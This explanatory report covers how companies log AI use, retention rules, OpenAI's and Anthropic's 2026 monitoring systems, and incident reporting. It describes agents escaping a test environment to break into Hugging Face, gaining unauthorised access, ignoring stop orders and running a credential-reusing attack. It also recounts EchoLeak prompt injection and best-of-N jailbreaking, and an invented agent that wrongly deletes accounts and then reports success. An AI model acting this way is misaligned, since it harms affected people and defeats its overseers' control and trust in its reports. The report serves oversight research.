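# Company-held logs of AI use: what they record, who sees them, and whether failures should be shared

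## What companies record when they use AI, and who can read it

Companies usually log their use of AI. A log can hold the instructions people typed, the model's answers, the actions an AI agent took in other software and the errors that came back. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out through tools, such as a database or a web browser. Engineers read the logs to fix faults and control costs, and security staff read them to see how employees and customers use the system. Few others see them; the company that trained the model often has only part of the record, and regulators and researchers normally have none of it. People disagree about whether they should have more, because the logs that show how AI fails in ordinary use also contain customers' names, employees' questions and trade secrets.

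### Who handles a request

A single request to an AI system can pass through several companies. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and sells access to it. Many customers reach the model through a cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service offers models from several developers. An application maker builds the product around the model: the screens, the standing instructions sent with every request, and the code that connects the model to its tools.

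The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to its customers. Some deployers build the application themselves. Many also hire an observability vendor, a firm whose software records and displays what the AI system did. Examples of such software include LangSmith (from LangChain), Langfuse and Datadog. Finally, the employee types the request and reads the answer, but can also bypass this arrangement by using a personal account that the employer never sees.

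### How a trace is built

Monitoring software organizes its records into traces. A trace is the ordered record of one task, made up of spans that each record one timed step, such as a call to the model or a database query. Spans can contain other spans. For example, the span for an agent's whole run contains the spans for every model call and tool call, so an engineer can open the run and find the step that went wrong.

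OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for spans so that tools from different firms can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a span for a model call to name the kind of operation and the service that handled it. The span should also include the model requested and an identifier for the conversation, if available, and the type of error if the call ended in one. Other recommended fields include the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, the randomness setting and the reason the model stopped writing. A span for a tool call gives the tool's name and an identifier for the call. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds spans for setting up an agent and for each time it runs, with the agent's name and version.

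The content of prompts, standing instructions, model outputs, and the arguments and results of an agent's tool calls goes in other fields, which are optional. OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. A company that wants this content can record it on the spans, but for live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it separately, with its own access rules, and putting a reference to it on the span. If a company does neither, its trace might show that an agent called a deletion tool at 10:42 and that the call took two seconds and raised no error, but not which records the agent deleted.

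Some observability vendors have the opposite default. LangSmith logs inputs and outputs unless the customer hides them, according to LangChain's guide to masking. Arize's tracing tools also have the settings that hide inputs and outputs off by default, according to its *Mask Span Attributes*. So two companies running the same agent can end up with very different evidence about it just because their engineers installed different libraries. The common format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry still lists its status as "Development", and a notice titled *Moved* links to a new repository for the current text.

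### How long the record lasts

LangSmith keeps a new trace for 14 days unless the customer extends it, according to LangChain's March 2026 support page, *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* After that, not even LangChain's support team can recover the trace. The limit for extended retention was 400 days at the time. According to LangChain's *Data retention*, the limit drops to 180 days for new traces on its cloud service from September 14, 2026.

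By default, LangSmith moves a trace to the extended tier, which keeps it longer, if an automatic evaluator scores it or an automation rule matches it. A note that an employee adds in LangSmith's own screens doesn't extend the retention period. When that period ends, LangSmith deletes the trace's inputs and outputs but indefinitely keeps some metadata for billing and analytics, along with anything an engineer has copied into a test dataset.

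Datadog keeps production traces of AI agents for 15 days by default and for 30, 60 or 90 days on other plans, according to its *Data Retention Periods*. Langfuse deletes no traces unless the customer sets a policy, according to its *Data Retention*, but customers of its cloud service can look back only 30 days, 90 days or three years, depending on what they pay. Companies that run Langfuse on their own servers keep all traces indefinitely by default.

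Some of these retention periods are shorter than the time an error can take to surface. Under Datadog's default, if a customer reports a fault 16 days after it happened, the trace is gone unless an engineer saved it. LangChain cites cost as a reason to keep less data. It also cites privacy law, because the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA require organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for.

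Model developers set their own retention rules. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for data that the company must keep by law and for conversations that its automated safety systems flag, which it may hold for up to two years. Anthropic states that it does not retain conversation content by default, even for customers without a ZDR agreement. However, it requires 30 days' retention for Fable and Mythos, the most capable models it sells. Anthropic softened this rule in November 2026 by letting enterprise customers keep the data on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

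When a company uses a model through a cloud host, the host may also store its data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a Bedrock customer can forbid all storage, let AWS pass data to the model developer, or accept the model's default terms, under which AWS may keep data to detect abuse but does not share it with the developer. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available on Bedrock only to customers who let AWS share data with the developer. Anthropic's own page from November says the retained data for these models is kept in the cloud host's environment, so the arrangement seems to have changed between the two dates.

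### A worked case

The following case is invented. A retailer with customers in France and California has bought an agent from an application maker. The agent runs on the retailer's own servers and calls a model over the internet. An employee asks it to merge duplicate customer accounts. The retailer has switched content capture on, so its trace is about as full as a trace gets:

1. The run opens. A span records the agent's name, its version and an identifier for the conversation.
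2. The agent makes its first model call. The input is the application maker's standing instructions plus the employee's request. The output is a request to search the customer database for accounts that share a surname and an address.
3. The agent runs the search, and the database returns a long list of matches.
4. The agent sends the list back to the model in a second call. The model's reasoning treats accounts at one address as one person, although many belong to couples, or to parents and their grown children. The output is a command to keep one account from each group and delete the others.
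5. The agent runs the command. The database deletes 1,200 accounts, every one of them live, and returns the number. The command was valid, so the span shows no error.
6. In a third call the model reads that result and writes that it has merged the duplicates successfully.
7. The run closes, again with no error.

Two days later, customers start complaining that they can't log in. Support staff open tickets, and a database engineer compares the customer table with a backup and restores 1,180 accounts. The other 20 customers had signed up after the backup ran, and their accounts are gone. All this is recorded in the ticketing system, the backup tool's log and probably a chat between two engineers, but not in the trace, because the agent had already finished. A search of the observability software for runs that ended in an error would not find this one, because OpenTelemetry's error field covers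 errors such as timeouts and refused connections, and the agent didn't encounter any.

The table shows what each party can see, assuming nobody volunteers anything.

| Party | Prompt | Reasoning | Tool results | False success message | Discovery of the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who made the request | Yes | If the screen shows it | If the screen shows them | Yes | If colleagues mention it | If colleagues mention it |
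| Retailer (deployer) | Yes | As far as the model returns it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Application maker | Only if it hosts the agent | Only if it hosts the agent | Only if it hosts the agent | Only if it hosts the agent | No | No |
| Observability vendor | Holds a copy if content capture is on | Holds a copy if captured | Holds a copy if content capture is on | Holds a copy if content capture is on | Only if staff add a note to the trace | Only if staff add a note to the trace |
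| Cloud host, if there is one | In transit; may keep a copy | In transit; may keep a copy | Only those the agent sends back to the model | In transit; may keep a copy | No | No |
| Model developer | In transit, unless a cloud host withholds it; may keep a copy | Same as for the prompt | Only those the agent sends back to the model | Same as for the prompt | No | No |

The model developer sees at most three model calls. Because the agent feeds each tool result back to the model, the figure of 1,200 deletions passes through the developer's servers, as does the claim of success. But the developer has no sign that the claim is false. The accounts looked like duplicates in the data the model received, so the run resembles many clean-ups that went well. The retailer discovers the failure two days later and does not share it outside the company.

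With some products, the developer holds more of the record. Anthropic sells agents that run on its own systems, and it keeps the transcripts of their sessions until the customer deletes them. It also offers business customers records through its Compliance API, including transcripts of employees' work in two of its applications, Claude Code and Cowork, which can be kept for six years by default. In these cases Anthropic may hold something close to the retailer's full trace. By contrast, Anthropic's standard tools for running commands, editing files or operating a computer screen work in the customer's environment, and Anthropic sees only what comes back to the model. In either case, the support tickets and the backup log stay with the customer.

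### Incidents, near misses and their causes

Whether the retailer has had an incident depends on the definition. In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction leads to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which lists the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The 20 customers who lost their accounts, along with any order history and store credit in them, plausibly fall under this definition. The 1,180 who were locked out for two days are a more arguable case, and statutes tend to define narrower classes of incident that might leave out all 1,200.

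A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If an engineer had noticed the number 1,200 within the hour and restored every account before anyone tried to log in, the retailer would have had a near miss, and its only written record might well have been a trace due for deletion in two weeks. The OECD's term "hazard" is broader, covering any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including dangers that have not yet produced a failure.

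Ezell and colleagues ask what an investigator would need in order to explain such an event, and borrow their method from aviation and other fields that study accidents as chains of causes. They sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent: its training data, its standing instructions, and the code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page that contains hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. (Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for visible behaviour and make no claim that an agent has a mind.)

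The activity log, their main source of evidence, is the full record of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of its tools and supporting software. The user's prompt and any outside information the agent read point to contextual factors. The standing instructions and the supporting software's logs point to system factors. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can help identify causes in all three groups.

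In the retailer's case, the prompt shows that nobody told the agent what counts as a duplicate. The reasoning shows that the model mistook a household for one person, which Ezell and colleagues would class as a failure of understanding. The scaffolding's logs show whether the software had any check on mass deletion and, if so, why it wasn't triggered. A retailer that kept only OpenTelemetry's default fields would have little beyond the metadata and couldn't determine any of this.

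A log can't always explain why a failure happened. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Training methods or a recent change to the model can also cause failures, and to investigate those causes, an investigator needs documents and change logs that only the model developer or the application maker has. In the retailer's case, the retailer knows what went wrong but may need an explanation from the developer, who may not know there was a failure.

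In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without any action by the user. They reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could list likely causes in each of their groups, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden text as an attacker's command or had recognised it and complied anyway. Those two faults might call for different repairs. The activity log and the model's reasoning could help to tell them apart, but the advisories included neither. This is only one example in support of a proposed method, and nobody has yet measured how much more often investigators find the cause when they have the logs.

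Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs by default for an initial period, and for longer where agents handle money or other people's accounts. OpenTelemetry's default is nearly the opposite. They add that a full investigation may be impossible where a ZDR agreement applies. That is true of the developer's copy, but the deployer can still keep its own trace, which is the better of the two in the retailer's case.

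### Does the information travel?

The retailer is free to tell the application maker or the model developer what happened, but evidence gathered by the US government suggests that such reports are far from routine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute NIST, held three workshops in April and May 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry attended, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) groups the participants' remarks by theme and presents them alongside excerpts from 87 papers.

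One gap they identify is an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Participants asked what they should report up or down the supply chain, and under what circumstances. One didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. Another complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of how much developers disclose. According to the index, developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on. Another paper they cite notes that no central body exists to receive reports.

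Participants said that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Some companies couldn't share their activity logs even if they wanted to, because the logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully pass on without consent, and because the companies have made privacy commitments to their business customers. When an AI system runs across many machines, its logs are scattered across them, and Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of combining these logs as a separate barrier. A deployer may therefore have no coherent record to share.

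Rao and colleagues present a well-organised collection of opinion, but they don't estimate how many failures deployers find or what share of those they report. People who attend a government workshop on monitoring probably care more about the subject than the average deployer does, and the workshops took place in spring 2025, before the retention rules of 2026. Still, the participants' complaint is much the same as the one in the published papers, and it is what we would expect if deployers find and fix failures themselves and have no routine for telling anyone else.

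People who accept all this disagree about what companies should share, and with whom. Some think the record belongs to the company that made it and should stay there. Many businesses lean that way. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and are looking to open models to get it. Anthropic's retention rule for its strongest models is based on the view that the model developer needs a copy of the traffic, at least temporarily, to catch misuse. Others want the law to require companies to report serious failures to a public authority. Still others want companies to share failures and near misses in confidence, through an exchange that removes names before anyone else reads them, or to open their logs to researchers under agreed conditions.

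## Should the customer or the model developer hold the record of model traffic?

When a company rents a model, part of its AI record passes through the developer's servers. This part, which engineers call model traffic, consists of the prompts the company sends and the answers it gets back. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their business customers argued over who should keep that traffic. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted no copy outside their control, while the developers wanted at least to search the traffic for signs of attack. By November both developers had begun offering systems that store the traffic in the customer's cloud account, where the developer's software can read it but its staff can't.

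### The case for leaving it with the customer

Businesses put information into prompts that they have promised to keep secret. A bank's analyst might paste in the terms of an unannounced merger. A lawyer might paste in a client's account of events, which legal privilege protects from the other side in court, but showing it to an outsider can put that protection at risk. A drug company's prompts might contain reports of side effects in named patients. More than 100 customers advised on Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and many of them work under rules about who may see such material. The customers generally accepted that a person should look at suspicious activity, but they wanted that person to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work.

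Contracts with clients are another obstacle to the developer holding the record. A company that lets a new supplier store its clients' data has to notify those clients, update their contracts and meet its own rules on storage and audits. The problem grows when one software firm sells to another. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, told Anthropic that it promises confidentiality to every customer. If Snowflake builds a model into its product and the model's developer keeps the traffic, the developer holds data from companies that never chose to deal with it.

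Customers also want the encryption keys. A company that holds the key to its own records can log each use of the key and cut off all access. A copy of the records held by the developer is one more target for thieves, and a court might order the developer to preserve it. Wells Fargo told Anthropic that it wanted to keep custody of the logs and the keys while Anthropic runs the detection.

The last argument for the customer is that it is better able to interpret the record and act on it. Security firms often attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. Their traffic looks much like a real attacker's, and only the firm can check whether there is a signed contract behind it. If an alert is real, the customer can cancel a stolen password or cut an agent's permissions the same day, while the developer can do little except refuse requests or close the account. The argument also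 applies to ordinary failures such as the retailer's, where only the retailer had the backup.

The law often sets conditions on storing data without forbidding it, so some of the legal claims go too far. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says banks, health providers and law firms have difficulties because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. But the GDPR lets a company pass personal data to a supplier that processes it on the company's instructions, under a suitable contract. Under US health law, Anthropic can store patient data for customers that sign the required agreement, as long as it applies safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. OpenAI also accepts patient data under some arrangements in which it retains content. Contracts with clients may be harder to get around, because a bank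 that has promised a thousand clients that no one else will hold their data can't change that promise by itself.

### The case for letting the developer look

The developers' main argument is that some attacks don't show up in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives one example, "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one will get the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. If each prompt has an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 500 will work about 92% of the time. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't detect this pattern, which would be obvious to anyone who saw the 500 requests together.

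Other attacks consist of questions that are harmless by themselves. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a defender might ask either question, but the two together may indicate a planned attack.

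Misuse is harder still to detect when it involves stolen credentials. Anthropic has seen attempted misuse by people who had stolen or misappropriated its business customers' credentials. A thief using a bank's access key looks like the bank, and any one request might be a routine question about code. A change in the account's behaviour, such as new subjects or activity at odd hours, can reveal the thief, but only to somebody who knows how the account was used before.

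The same goes for agents that go wrong during long tasks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after the user has told it to stop. A reviewer who hasn't seen the order to stop might see nothing wrong with the later action. Agents have already gone wrong in practice. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

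There is decent evidence that attacks spread across several agents and sessions happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. It is unclear how much retaining traffic helps, because neither Anthropic's retention policy nor its September announcement gives the number of attacks that stored traffic has exposed after a request-by-request filter missed them, and outsiders can't work it out without the traffic.

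The argument also may not justify keeping the full text of model traffic. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label traffic as suspicious or not. A long enough run of suspicious labels on one account could reveal a campaign.

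Labels record only what the classifiers were set up to detect at the time. If a developer discovers a new kind of jailbreak, it can search for earlier uses only in text that has been kept. This is probably the best reason to keep the content itself for some weeks, but it doesn't settle whether the customer or the developer should store it.

### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It changed things only for organisations with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one under controlled conditions, for example after an automated system flagged it, and Anthropic recorded every access in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter.

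Customers with ZDR agreements had negotiated stronger terms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written for the firm's corporate clients, warned that the rule overrode those agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. It also warned that a company's existing software suppliers could switch to one of these models overnight, which might put the company's data under the rule even if it had never bought anything from Anthropic. Forrester's suggestion that the 30-day window brought "potential government visibility" closer is weaker. It relies on a similar period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and that order is about models, not customers' conversations.

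Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow, announcing on August 19 that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models and previewing a system called Private Safety Processing. It noted that some recent releases had forced customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. But it agreed with Anthropic on the main technical point, that judging requests one at a time was no longer enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were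 not yet public, which left outsiders with little to test the promise against.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until EFS was ready. Anthropic had designed EFS with its customers and with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. That much consultation must have begun well before OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic was probably already looking for an alternative when it called retention essential, though competition may have sped up the work.

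Anthropic's *Covered Models* still applies the 30-day minimum by default to six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on November 9. Headlines that Anthropic had dropped its requirement were therefore only partly right. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) offer covers only the Fable models, and mainly customers' internal business applications. Anthropic may withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse.

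Both companies then delivered more or less what they had promised. OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by Convective, a firm that sells advice on adopting AI. OpenAI's promised white paper also came out, since by late November the company was referring customers to one of its appendices for details. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS had entered public beta by November 24.

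### How Private Safety Processing works

For a customer with ZDR, the process works roughly as follows. The storage details come from Convective's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, and the rest comes from OpenAI's announcement.

1. The customer sends a request. OpenAI's existing safety systems judge it by itself, as they did before.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response. It writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer may not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy.
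3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. They look for signs such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as routine research, or an agent exceeding its authority. If the customer has turned on its own encryption key, OpenAI's key is not enough to open a record.
4. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
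5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own systems, and it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content if it wants to appeal or to support an investigation.

The one exception to the ban on human review is images that OpenAI's scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has people check them, because US law requires it to report such material.

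The second step matters because, if Convective has the guide right, the system stores only the exchanges that a classifier flags or a sampling rule selects. A patient attacker who asks only harmless-looking questions may never trigger the classifier, and whether the system stores any of those questions then depends on how much traffic it samples.

OpenAI's commitment to ZDR also has conditions. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval for ZDR. It may later exclude particular models from a customer's ZDR by giving written notice. It can then apply "Private Retention", in which it stores the content encrypted on its own infrastructure and no person reads it unless the law requires that. It can instead apply "Safety Retention", in which its staff may read whatever its classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary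 to investigate or prevent severe risks. Safety Retention is much like Anthropic's June rule, which differs mainly in applying to a whole class of models rather than to individual customers.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

Anthropic's system follows a similar path. This is how it runs with every privacy option switched on, as Anthropic and Pogorelec describe it:

1. The customer sends a request, and Anthropic's filters screen it individually.
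2. The prompts and outputs go to the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. They can also pick up agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.
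4. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer collects it from its storage or through an API, and can load it into the software its security team already uses for alerts.
5. The customer's staff investigate and decide what to do. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

Anthropic is less exact than OpenAI about what the developer learns. Its announcement says the flags go "directly to the customer" and doesn't describe a separate signal for Anthropic. The assurance that no copies remain is also hard to reconcile with the two-year exception for flagged conversations, which Anthropic applies "regardless of arrangement". A careful customer would want the contract to specify which rule applies.

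Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys or fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of these, though the cloud host bills for storage and data transfer. Customers that choose fully automated review can't submit new batch jobs or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. Anthropic would hold nearly the full trace of agents run on that service, so it will see least of the agents used by the customers that most want privacy.

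The cloud hosts have a larger role here than in OpenAI's system. According to Pogorelec, the host operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, and all the data stays in the host's environment. Anthropic's position is weaker there than in its direct sales because it doesn't run the monitoring. Microsoft's Foundry service didn't yet support EFS in late November. To use a covered model, a Foundry customer with ZDR has to open a separate Azure subscription with retention turned on, unless it has a temporary exemption from Anthropic.

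The table compares the two systems with Anthropic's standard rule. The EFS column describes the system when the customer has chosen all three options, and the OpenAI column describes the version for ZDR customers.

| | Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud host on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
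| Content stored | All prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule picks |
| Period | At least 30 days; up to two years if flagged | A rolling window | 30 days |
| Encryption keys | Customer's own key is optional for eligible organisations | Customer's | OpenAI's key can't open records alone if the customer turns on its own |
| What the review looks for | Misuse that shows only across many requests | Cyber and biological misuse, stolen credentials, agents exceeding users' intentions | Probing, coordinated accounts, disguised threats, agents exceeding their authority |
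| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Can the developer's staff read content? | Yes, approved reviewers, mainly if flagged | No | Only if the customer shares it, apart from suspected child abuse images |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

### What customer custody gives up

In August, Gogia described the disagreement as being about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. That is a good sign that the developer doesn't need to hold the traffic as long as its software can read it, although some things are harder without holding it.

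A developer that holds the records can link attacks on different customers. If a thief uses keys stolen from ten companies, each company sees only its own share of the activity, but a reviewer at the developer could compare all ten. Both announcements mention patterns across accounts, but neither explains whether the software can combine records from different customers' storage. If it can't, OpenAI might still notice ten alerts of the same category in a week, but it would learn much less from them than from the text.

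The customer may also be the one misusing the model, in which case the alert goes to the suspect. OpenAI's category-and-severity signal still gives it some basis to act. Both companies also limit their systems to eligible customers, so preventing this kind of misuse depends largely on how well they vet them. Anthropic is stricter where it has loosened its safeguards. Its programme for wider cybersecurity access requires data retention from all participants except organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos, which can keep ZDR there too.

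Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed that the customer is now responsible for reviewing alerts. Large banks have security teams on duty at night, but at a smaller firm a warning about a stolen key could sit unread over a weekend while the thief keeps using the key. The developer's staff can't read the conversations to confirm what happened.

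Customers, for their part, must trust that the software does only what the developer promises. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes two techniques that could help: confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a machine that even the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Developers have to change their detectors as attackers change tactics, and each new version is a program that the customer hasn't checked. Tetali also lists appeals and incidents, which may require a person to look at the content that the system is built to hide.

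For large, well-staffed companies, the case for customer custody seems stronger than the case for developer custody. These companies have duties to their clients, and automated review can preserve much of the detection developers say they need. The case is less clear for small firms and for customers the developer has little reason to trust.

### An ordinary failure would probably go unnoticed

This would have done little for the retailer whose agent deleted 1,200 live accounts while merging duplicates. Anthropic's retention rule covers only its strongest models, and a clean-up job may well run on a cheaper one. If the agent used an OpenAI model without ZDR, OpenAI would hold the three model calls for up to 30 days, but in logs kept to monitor for abuse, which this failure didn't involve.

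Suppose the retailer did use EFS or Private Safety Processing. The employee had permission to make the request, nobody had stolen a password, and the agent used the database access it had been given. Nothing in the exchange resembles a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon, so a classifier would have little reason to refer it, and OpenAI's system might never store it.

The category most likely to produce an alert is the one for agents that exceed their users' intentions. A capable reviewing model that read the list of matches might notice that the first names differed, and if it raised an alert within the hour, the retailer could have restored most of the accounts before anyone complained. But the two companies' examples are an agent that breaks into a system and one that ignores an order to stop. An agent that follows its instructions but misjudges the data is much harder to tell from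 one doing its job. Alerts for every large deletion would overwhelm security teams with false alarms.

The developer would learn little even from a correct alert. OpenAI would learn its category and severity, but nothing about households or surnames. Anthropic might learn even less. Engineers at either company would still have no example they could use to teach a model to tell a family from a duplicate account.

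The retailer shouldn't count on the stored traffic as a substitute for its own trace, either. Gogia stresses that Private Safety Processing detects abuse and isn't a forensic record for the business, and that OpenAI never claimed it was. OpenAI expects customers to investigate with the information in their own systems. If the retailer has let its trace expire after 14 days, the safety records may not cover the exchange it needs, or its staff may not be able to use them readily.

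The dispute was about model traffic, but much of the evidence about ordinary failures is elsewhere. Some of it is in tool results that never go back to the model. If an agent sends data to tools that other companies host, OpenAI leaves retention of that data to those companies' policies. Some product changes move the record further from the developer. For example, Anthropic is testing a feature that exports traces in the OpenTelemetry format to a service the customer picks, where Anthropic no longer controls the data.

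Outcomes are even harder for the developer to see. A rule that gave it every prompt for 30 days would not give it the retailer's support tickets. It is also unclear whether the developer could use the traffic to study mistakes of this kind, because Anthropic has promised, according to Forrester, to use the retained data only for safety. The announcements of the two systems describe only one way for a customer to send content back, which OpenAI offers for appeals, clarifications and investigations of abuse. A retailer that wanted to warn the developer about a bad database clean-up would have to find another way.

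## The case for a legal duty to report failures

The retailer has no legal duty to tell the model developer about its failed clean-up. Supporters of mandatory reporting think most companies in its position will not report failures until the law requires it. Reporting a failure draws questions from customers, journalists and regulators, while much of the benefit goes to other companies that avoid the same mistake. The company learns from its own failure whether or not it reports it.

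As of December 2026, few such laws apply to deployers. The EU has passed logging and reporting duties that will cover some deployers, but it has postponed the main duties until at least December 2027. California and New York require reports only from companies that train the most powerful models. The GDPR is the law most likely to apply to the retailer. It requires companies to report lost personal data, but not to explain what their AI did.

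### Why supporters think it takes a law

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue for adverse event reporting, in which a government agency collects reports of harm and unexpected failures once a product is in use. US agencies already do this for vaccines, cars and aircraft. California's governor requested the study, which takes no position on particular bills.

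Supporters of a legal duty to report argue that no test before release finds every problem, and that regulators can't list in advance all the harms to look for. If companies must report any event that does material damage to life, property or finances, regulators can learn about dangers nobody predicted. Collecting the reports in one place can also reveal a weakness that several systems share. If 50 retailers each had one bad data clean-up, each might blame its own records, but an agency with all 50 reports could see that a model was mistaking households for people.

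Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as the agency learns from the reports. The agency would pass reports to regulators with relevant expertise and could share anonymised findings with other companies. Reporting might be mandatory for model developers and voluntary for "downstream users", which would include the retailer.

This last suggestion fits the retailer's case badly, because the developer would have to report a failure it doesn't know about, while the retailer, which does know, would not have to. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest placing mandatory duties at the points in the supply chain where gathering information matters most. For ordinary failures, that seems to favour a duty on deployers.

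*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) bases its argument on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down but couldn't tell where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then published a summary, although Arnold and Llerena doubt that any US state law on AI required it to.

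The summary left out much of what outsiders needed to judge the event. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI noticed the breach, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. An activity log and OpenAI's internal records could answer most of these questions. Arnold and Llerena argue that while disclosure remains voluntary, companies that offer such details will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

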